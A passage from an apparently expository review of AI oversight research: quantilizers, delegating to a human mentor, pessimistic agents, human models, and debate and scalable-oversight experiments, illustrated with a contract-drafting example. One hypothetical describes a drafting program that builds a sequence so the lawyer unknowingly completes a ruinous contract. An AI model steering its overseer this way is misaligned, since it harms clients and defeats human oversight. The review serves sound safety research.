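The bound weakens as q falls because the ruinous drafts may all be among the highest-scoring ones. They make up a millionth of everything she might write, but up to a ten-thousandth of the best 1%, and they could make up all of the best millionth. At q = 1 the program imitates her, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. It is quite plausible that most of the ruinous drafts score near the top, since a draft can often save money by giving up a protection that the score doesn't count.

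If the designer knows only the average harm of the lawyer's drafts, no other rule gets a better expected score with the same protection. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the draft whose probability the program raises most, so to keep expected harm within 1/q times the lawyer's average, the program can't multiply any draft's probability by more than 1/q. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected score by multiplying the probabilities of the top-scoring drafts by the full 1/q.

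The program has to learn P from the lawyer's past drafts, and the factor 1/q also multiplies errors in the learned distribution. If that distribution gives ruinous drafts a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

The bound can also fail over a series of decisions. Suppose a contract with three clauses is ruinous if all three are among the 1% that save the most money, and harmless otherwise. A lawyer who chooses the clauses independently writes this combination one time in a million. A program that quantilizes each clause separately with q = 0.01 writes it every time. Quantilizing whole contracts restores the factor of 100, but then the program needs an accurate distribution over whole contracts.

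### Learning where some mistakes are permanent

A quantilizer doesn't learn from its results, and ordinary trial and error is dangerous when a single mistake can be permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Without prior knowledge, every learner does badly in at least one of them.

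Kosoy therefore lets the program hand any decision to an adviser and observe what she does. The theorem requires her to be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state:

- she never takes an action that destroys value in the long run;
- she takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

The second condition can be very weak. If every action is harmless, an adviser who picks at random among ten actions satisfies it for any ε below 0.1.

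The program starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals it picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane adviser takes no unsafe ones. Otherwise the program delegates to the adviser.

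Let T be the number of rounds that matter, roughly 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. Kosoy proves that the average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks like T^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows like T^(1/4). Making T 10,000 times larger therefore divides the shortfall by 10 and multiplies the delegations by only 10. But the bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, it guarantees nothing until T passes about 46 million, even with its unknown constant set to 1.

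### Pessimism and precedent

One of Kosoy's hypotheses has to describe the adviser correctly. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the much weaker assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable set, which could include every policy that a computer program can express. The policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so a mentor can tire or change her mind. The oracles in the debate theorems can't do this unless the question includes the cause of the change.

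Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It takes the most probable ones until they cover a share κ of its belief (β in their notation), such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if, under these two models, she would do better than its own worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst case has a value of zero.

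The main safety theorem covers any event E that has not happened yet and that a program could recognise with limited computing resources. If κ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it.

The proof adds a gloomy twin to the true model of the world. The twin is identical except that all rewards are zero once E has happened. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio c of the twin's probability to the true model's never changes. If κ is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers, and causing E is worth zero in the worst case. The agent therefore does something else or defers. If w is the initial probability of the true model, the probability that the agent ever causes E first is at most

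(1 − κ) / (c · w).

Suppose that describing E takes 20 extra bits, so that c is about one in a million, and that w is 1%. To bring the bound down to 1%, 1 − κ must be about 10⁻¹⁰. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period would increase w but not change c. Nobody can calculate c for a catastrophe they can't describe, so a designer can't tell whether a particular κ is high enough for it.

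The probability of deferring tends to 0 over time, but Cohen and Hutter do not prove how quickly. The method is tractable only for very simple sets of models.

### How often the machine has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does prove rates. In each of T rounds, the program sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it her action m(x). Let s(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if the program takes action a. The program never observes s, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds safely minus the program's. The aim is for the regret to approach 0 as T grows, while the program asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

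The main assumption is *local generalization*. What the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

|s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and L is a constant.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any program that asks in a shrinking share of rounds has a regret that approaches 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the program learns nothing about one section by asking about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the program asks about 1,000 of them in a million rounds. It has to guess in the other 9,000. Each wrong guess has an average probability of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, but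 the program makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, because their agent has unlimited time to learn about one fixed world, while Plaut and colleagues allow a new and more complicated world for every T.

Their positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The program predicts her action with a standard learning algorithm, but asks her instead whenever the input is far from every earlier input where she took that action. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and asking limits how dangerous each one is. If n numbers describe an input, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor.

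*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to environments where the agent's actions affect later situations and it also has to earn rewards. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts independently, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids incurs the full loss. Cohen and Hutter's result on rewards compares the agent and mentor from the agent's current state, so an agent already in an inescapable trap could satisfy it.

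In the 2025 theorem, the number of requests grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With all other factors set to 1, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of the first million rounds with a request | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Describing a contract clause surely takes more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a stock of the mentor's past decisions, so that the program doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space of situations. The program must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which they describe as a major open problem.

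A capable mentor may be impractical to consult at all. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain when the input is unfamiliar. This helps only where abstaining is safe, as it usually is for a program deciding whether to sign a contract, but not for a car driving in traffic.

### Whether a safe mentor is a human model

Boltzmann rationality assigns a probability to every choice a person could make, whereas a safety assumption restricts only a small part of their behaviour. A lawyer who picks the worse draft in 80% of comparisons because its wording is familiar violates the Boltzmann model, but she is still a safe mentor if neither draft is dangerous.

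In another respect, assuming that the mentor is safe can be stronger than assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every available action with some positive probability. If β is 3 and signing a ruinous contract is worth 5 less to her than refusing, she signs with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁵), or about one in 3.3 million. That is low enough for a quantilizer, but Kosoy's theorem requires exactly zero. A person who follows the Boltzmann formula with a finite β is therefore not ε-sane if one of her options is a trap. Neither assumption implies the other.

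The assumption that the human acts safely is easier to check in principle than the Boltzmann model, because disasters are usually visible, while the Boltzmann model relates her choices to values that nobody can observe. But showing with 95% confidence that she signs a ruinous contract less than once in a million decisions would take about three million decisions without a disaster. At ten decisions per working day, that is about 1,200 years of work. The records of a whole profession could be large enough, but they would describe its average member rather than her.

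Plaut and colleagues prove that the program is nearly as safe as its mentor, much as a debate theorem proves that the verdict equals M(H). The mentor's own safety is a separate premise. Suppose she signs a ruinous contract one time in 10,000. Her chance of signing none is 37% over 10,000 contracts and below 0.01% over 100,000. Over 100,000 contracts, a program that is certain to ruin its client would therefore have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build the system if no mentor is almost always safe.

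### What the machine gives up

These guarantees largely restrict a machine to what its mentor already knows. A quantilizer can choose only drafts that the lawyer might have written. In Plaut and colleagues' theorems, the mentor is also the benchmark for performance, so a program that learns to match a mediocre lawyer satisfies them.

Kosoy's program can do much better than its adviser. If she chooses the best clause only one time in ten and never chooses a ruinous one, the program can learn to choose the best clause almost every time. This depends on a correct reward function, which the program needs to recognise the best clause, and on the second condition of sanity, which guarantees that the adviser sometimes uses that clause. The theorem does not cover clauses that no lawyer has thought of.

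Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also argue informally that it would often do better than a human mentor, because people frequently miss patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen, and an agent with κ = 99% could exploit them. But the safety theorem in the example above required 1 − κ to be about 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that pessimistic could exploit only patterns that are almost beyond doubt, so the argument for high performance assumes far less pessimism than the safety guarantee may require.

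### Mentors in unfamiliar situations

The program asks for help mainly in situations unlike those it has seen the mentor handle, and many of these will be new to her too. Suppose the mentor is a lawyer who signs a ruinous contract one time in 100,000 when the type is familiar, but one time in 50 when it is new. If the program sends her 500 contracts of new types, she will sign about ten ruinous ones, whereas judging by her record on familiar types, we would expect almost none. The relative guarantee can still hold, because she would have made the same mistakes without the program.

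Plaut and colleagues' assumptions allow the human to make consistent mistakes but not isolated ones. If she wrongly approves one clause but would reject a nearly identical one, her decisions violate local generalization, because copying the first decision in the second case is much more dangerous than asking her. When this assumption fails, the program may repeat a mistake that she made only once.

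In Kosoy's setting, a mistake by the adviser can also mislead the program. Suppose a clause ruins the client one time in ten, and the adviser signs it by mistake, but the client isn't ruined. Every hypothesis under which she would never sign it now has probability zero. The program then treats the clause as safe, because every remaining hypothesis describes a sane adviser who might sign it.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event E. Once the mentor has caused E, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. A second occurrence of E counts as a new event, but its description is longer, so the agent may have to be more pessimistic to avoid it.

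The agent can also lead the mentor into situations she would not have reached alone. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays 1/2. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. The mentor would probably never cause E by herself, but with the agent, E is certain to happen eventually. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that triggers E, so the mentor probably will.

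A drafting program could do the same with a contract. It could write 399 clauses, each with a precedent, and leave the lawyer to choose the final clause that makes the combination ruinous. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if it is so complicated that we could trust her never to stumble into it. That is a reason to copy her actions instead of relying on her to intervene. But if the program has already taken every step except the last, she could complete the sequence by accident.

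## Experiments that test the assumptions about people

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test whether people behave as the theorems assume. In one, they give a learning algorithm a wrong model of a person and measure how much worse it performs. In the other, they ask judges to assess AI systems' answers and count the judges' mistakes. Many of the people in these experiments are simulated, and many of the judges are language models, so fewer of the results are about humans than one might expect.

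### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had a good reason to use simulated people in *Human irrationality*. An experimenter has to know the true preferences to score an algorithm that infers them. With a real person, the experimenter would have to infer those preferences too, using the kind of assumption under test. A simulated person's preferences are known because the programmer chose them.

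A perfect planner works out the value of each situation by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next, and picks the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues produce eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann rationality, by changing one part of this calculation at a time. For example, an optimist overrates the probability of good outcomes, a loss-averse person gives losses too much weight, and a short-sighted person looks only a few steps ahead.

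The first experiment used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm observed up to 30 actions and then calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Its score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better. An algorithm that learned nothing would assign all 64 the same probability and score ln 64, or about 4.16.

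When the algorithm had the correct model of the person, it learned more from some degree of every type of irrationality, except loss aversion, than from perfect rationality. When it assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, it did much worse, and in some cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour. Using the wrong model made a far larger difference than the type of irrationality did.

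A small grid world shows how this happens. The person walks on ice towards one of two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and loses 10 if she falls into a hole. One move in five takes her in an unintended direction. In one case, the person plans at most four steps ahead, so she heads for the nearby reward without considering the distant one. The algorithm assumes that she considered both, so it infers that the near reward can't be worth much less than the far one.

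Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4. Ignoring discounting and the risk of falling, the Boltzmann model with β = 10 gives her choice of the near reward a probability of about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion. The algorithm will then favor almost any other explanation over the true one. A wrong model can therefore be worse than no inference, because it leads the algorithm to assign high probability to a wrong explanation.

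If an algorithm has a correct model of a person's short-sightedness, that short-sightedness can help it infer her reward function. A person who looks five steps ahead goes for the near reward if that reward is worth 1 and makes the detour to the far one if the near reward is worth 0. A rational person makes the detour in both cases, so her route doesn't reveal which case it is. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. The algorithm's log loss was 0.69 after observing a driver who planned three steps ahead, which corresponds to a probability of 50% for the true reward function, and 1.38 after observing one who planned seven steps ahead, which corresponds to the 25% it started with. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead all behaved similarly, whereas the short-sighted ones left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

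Skalse and Abate proved that a slightly wrong discount rate can ruin the inferred reward in the worst case, while Chan and colleagues measured the average case. In many of their tests, an algorithm that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree still did far better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, whether that was a steep discount rate instead of a short planning horizon or the reverse. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' view that better human models give better rewards. But the reward functions in the random worlds had only three unknown numbers, and each simulated person had exactly one bias, whereas real people have several at once and nobody has a complete list of them.

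### Mistakes that people repeat

The Boltzmann model also assumes that a person's errors are independent of each other. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates why this is a problem, using the example of a person who walks to work. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days in a row. If the model gives A a probability of 27% each day, it gives four days of A in a row a probability of about 0.5%, and its prediction for the fifth day is still only 27%.

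Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where a policy π fixes how the person acts in every situation and J(π) is the total reward it is expected to earn. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones. But what she does on Monday is now evidence about her policy, and so about what she will do on Tuesday. After four days of route A, the model predicts A.

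Both models were tested on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game sets the goal, so the reward function is known and the experiment tests only the human model. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted a player's next action no better than chance. The policy version predicted almost as well as a model trained on many recordings of human play, even though it learned about each player only from their earlier moves in a game of less than three minutes.

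For theorems about inferring preferences, Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if a model can't explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the reward from what they do. Their evidence comes from one game, but few other studies test the Boltzmann formula on real people. Repeated mistakes are also a problem for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem on humans who answer at random, because it assumes that repeated answers to a question are independent.

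The policy version improves predictions, but it can make preferences harder to infer. Suppose we don't know which route she likes. The Boltzmann model treats four days of taking route A as four separate pieces of evidence that she likes A. If people choose out of habit, those four days amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners using each human model. Partners trained with the policy version did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but they played with a program that imitated people rather than with real people. A partner that could remember earlier moves did about as well as one that couldn't, which is surprising because the policy version's whole advantage is that it uses earlier moves. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are hard to train.

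### Assistants trained on eight models of a builder

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared human models on a larger scale, in an assistance game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that only she can see. The assistant has to work out from her actions what she is building and help her. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 goals.

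The assistant learns by playing with a simulated person, so the designer has to choose a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight:

- Two were agents trained to maximise the reward, one with the learning algorithm PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO agent got a bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational.
- Three imitated people, using 18 recorded sessions with five players. One learned from sessions in which the player built alone, one from sessions with a human assistant, and one from both.
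- Three started from these imitators and added planning, so that they looked for rewarding actions but stayed close to what a person would do.

The table compares four of the models with real people. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions when they build alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
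| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.98 corresponds to giving the person's actual action a probability of about 1 in 7. The PPO model gives it a probability of about 1 in 200,000. That is worse than guessing evenly among the 20,000 or so possible actions, which would give a cross-entropy of about 9.9.

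Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant on each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight models, playing 100 games per pair. They recorded how much of the house each pair finished and how many actions the simulated person needed. Assistants trained on the imitators with planning did best. Those trained on the two reward-maximising models did worst, which Laidlaw and colleagues take as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

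They don't test why, but the table suggests an explanation. A reward-maximising builder finishes about four fifths of the house in three minutes, so its assistant has little left to do and gets little practice at helping. Such a builder presumably also puts nearly every block in the right place. Its assistant can then treat each block as reliable evidence about the blueprint, and will be misled when a real person makes a mistake.

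The results also suggest that the most accurate human model may not produce the best assistant. Hong and colleagues' theorem measures a human model's error by its KL divergence from real behaviour. Cross-entropy ranks models in the same order as KL divergence for a given set of recordings, and it ranks the pure imitator as closest to people. But the imitators with planning produced better assistants. The pure imitator builds too slowly, apparently because each small error takes it into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. A measure averaged over the situations people get into doesn't include these further errors.

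The imitation models also did better with a memory. Without one, the cross-entropy of the best imitator rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Real players therefore violate a simplifying assumption in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of the game, that the human's action depends only on the current state and her goal. Part of the memory's benefit may come from differences between people, since a model with a memory can tell from earlier moves how skilled a player is.

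Finally, 16 people tried the assistant trained on the last model in the table. Each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in varying order, were alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to copy a human assistant, and with an experienced human player. Participants rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.1 for the new assistant, 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

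The trial shows that a human model made from 18 recordings can be good enough to help strangers with this task. It doesn't show that assistants trained on reward-maximising models would have failed with real people, because no participant worked with one. The experimenters also gave the participants their goals, so the trial doesn't test the harder problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which an assistant has to find out what someone really wants.

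### How people came to outperform a model

The other experiments concern people as judges. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people alone. In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to a language model before answering difficult questions. The participants did better than the model alone or people without it, and said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts. This suggested that people can detect the errors of a system that knows more than they do.

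Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation. On the questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Across 399 cases, people wrote an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

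Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose someone knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 55% on her own. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. This strategy raises her score to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%, 12 percentage points above the model's, even though she accepts all of the model's mistakes on questions she can't answer. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, she adds less than one percentage point.

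The message counts don't prove that people did this, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong whatever they did in the conversation. But Recchia and colleagues also looked at questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so nobody could know the answers beforehand. They found no link there between conversation length and accuracy, as their explanation predicts.

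### Two new experiments with people

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four hard questions, each with two possible answers. All of them could talk to a language model that was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds that reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong.

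The main experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they:

1. said how likely they thought each of the two answers was;
2. read the answer of the language model GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time";
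3. gave new probabilities;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who had accepted all its answers without research would have done at least as well.

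This result bears on the off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, a machine that is right 75% of the time benefits from deferring only if the person errs less than 25% of the time. These people erred 26% or 27% of the time. That is too close to 25% to mean much, but the result shows no sign that a machine would have gained by asking them.

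Participants' judgment had some value, because they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But even when it was wrong, they were more confident in it after their research than before. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. In their written explanations, participants often said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right.

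However, some of this confidence was reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the probability that the answer is right rises from 75% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%. A perfectly rational person would therefore become more confident in most of the wrong answers too. To measure how much of the increase was bias, the experiment would have needed a group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer first.

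The research was a weak check. Experts looked at the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee depends on q, which is how often a check passes a false claim, and here q was high. Their protocol can handle a weak check if the reviewer knows it is weak and gives it little weight. The participants seem to have given it too much weight, though the experiment wasn't designed to measure q.

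Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern only simple methods and are weak evidence about oversight in general. They didn't test debates with several turns, and expert judges might have done better than lay people.

### Debate with human judges

Experiments on debate had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. But Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges who couldn't see the text did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the human judges' errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges, found smaller gains on tasks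 where no text was hidden from the judge.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who always trusts the adviser is right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues propose comparing new methods with an adviser that argues for its own best answer, as in their own experiments. They know of no published test in which human judges did better with another method than with a leading model advising them this way.

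*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people. It involved 507 people in five experiments on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds, and each person judged only one exchange. Carro and colleagues asked people for their opinion beforehand and arranged the groups so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

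Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. With a single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These figures support Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the advantage of the truth was modest, since about two judges in five still chose the false claim after hearing an honest debater of equal ability.

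Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so it isn't evidence of any effect.

When Carro and colleagues combined judges' individual judgments in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. If each judge were right 57.6% of the time and their errors were independent, a simple majority would be right 61% of the time with three judges and 66% with seven. Voting therefore seems to help about as much as it would if errors were independent, although the comparison is loose because the votes had different weights.

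Discussion was less reliable. In groups whose members were alike, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when those who were right had been more confident. In diverse groups the reverse happened. How well Chen and colleagues' suggestion of asking several people and taking the majority answer works therefore depends on how the people are chosen and whether they talk first.

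### Language models in place of people

Carro and colleagues ran most of their experiments with language models as judges, and the results differed from those with people. With debate, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Voting and discussion brought no significant improvement, regardless of how many models took part. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, since these two models could already answer most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve. The results still show that experiments with model judges can't simply replace experiments with people.

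In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps, using only models as participants. One strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. Every problem had automatic tests or a hidden solution, so the researchers could check the judge's verdict.

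The table gives the gain from adding the critic, on a score out of 100 that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself instead of summarising what the others said.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
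| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the gains in the first three rows are significant, and the first falls to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. With only five pairs, they can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability.

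The debate theorems assume a judge that always carries out the check, but the two weakest judges here often stopped checking once they had a critic to quote. A designer could prevent this by making the check a fixed step of the procedure. The results are also consistent with the simplest protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which one objection is enough, because the critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit. Further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

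In most of these experiments, a judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason scores as well as one who has found the real mistake. The difference matters for debate, where the judge has to recognise the particular fault that the honest debater names. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the study of confirmation bias, provides data for telling the two kinds of judge apart. It contains worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, in which experts have marked most of the errors. One set consists of arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about what the fault is. Recchia and colleagues tested eight language models on the data, but nobody has yet used it to test a method of oversight.

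### Measuring an error rate over a distribution

Irving's version of debate requires an upper bound on people's error rate over a stated distribution of questions. None of these experiments estimates such a rate for people. Guan and colleagues measured one, but for an image classifier that stood in for the human.

Carro and colleagues measured their 57.6% in a group they had arranged so that half the people started out wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps only questions on which two expert models disagree, which makes the test demanding, but accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of accuracy on others. Recchia and colleagues come closest to testing the assumptions, with a fixed set of questions and answers verified by experts. Their participants gave about 5,000 answers, but to only 48 different questions. More participants would give a more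 precise measure of how people do on those 48, but not of how they do on others. The participants also judged whole questions, whereas in the proofs the human judges the small problems that a larger one has been broken into.

The UK AI Security Institute lists systematic human error as an open problem in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. It also calls for experiments on how stable protocols are with real people, and says it knows of no earlier work on this. When the agenda was written, no one had tried prover-estimator debate with human participants.

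A study that measured what Irving's proof needs could use the contract example:

1. The researchers define a pool of questions about single clauses, of the kind the full procedure M would ask, and draw 1,200 at random.
2. Experts with plenty of time establish the right answers, without seeing the answers of the lawyers or of any AI system.
3. Lawyers answer the questions in the time they would have in practice. Several weeks later they answer some of them again.
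4. The researchers train debaters to win in front of such lawyers, collect the questions that these debates lead to, and repeat the measurement on a sample of them.
5. Some lawyers see only the question, and others see the debate that led to it.

If the lawyers got six of the 1,200 questions wrong, the estimated error rate would be 0.5%, and the researchers could be 95% confident that it was below 1%. At 20 minutes per question, the first round of answers would take 400 hours. That isn't prohibitive, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' research spent about 1,700 hours on it. The experts' own errors are a more serious limit, because if they are wrong about 2% of the questions, no sample is large enough to confirm an error rate of 1%.

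The repeated questions would separate careless slips from fixed misreadings. If lawyers err on 10% of questions, they will be wrong both times on about 3 questions out of 300 if the errors are independent, and on about 30 if they are fixed. The fourth step would measure the most important figure, which is how much the error rate rises when debaters choose the questions. The last step would test whether a lawyer's answer depends only on the question, as all the debate theorems with an oracle assume.

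Some of the material already exists in *FindTheFlaws*, for which experts individually checked 522 sentences on contract law and the law of evidence and 2,282 on surgery. The sentences come from solutions that language models wrote to selected questions, so an error rate measured on them would not apply to legal or surgical questions in general.

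## What a proof assistant checks and what stays a premise

Measurements of people's error rates, however careful, can support a proof's premises but can't serve as steps in the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean help show which claims are proved and which are assumed, because everything a proof uses has to appear in a file that anyone can read.

### What the software does

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that the user of a proof assistant states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof, and the program checks every step against a small set of logical rules. Users of Lean mostly write short instructions called tactics. Lean turns these into a single formal object, the proof term, and a small trusted part of the program, the *kernel*, checks it. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the tactics, and whether they came from insight or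 guesswork.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) treats translating a statement from ordinary mathematics into Lean and proving the Lean statement as separate jobs. Lean's kernel fully checks the proof, but no general automatic check exists for the translation, so experts have to read the Lean statement and decide whether it means what it should. If the theorem is about people, the statement these experts have to read includes the human model.

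### The lawyer as a variable

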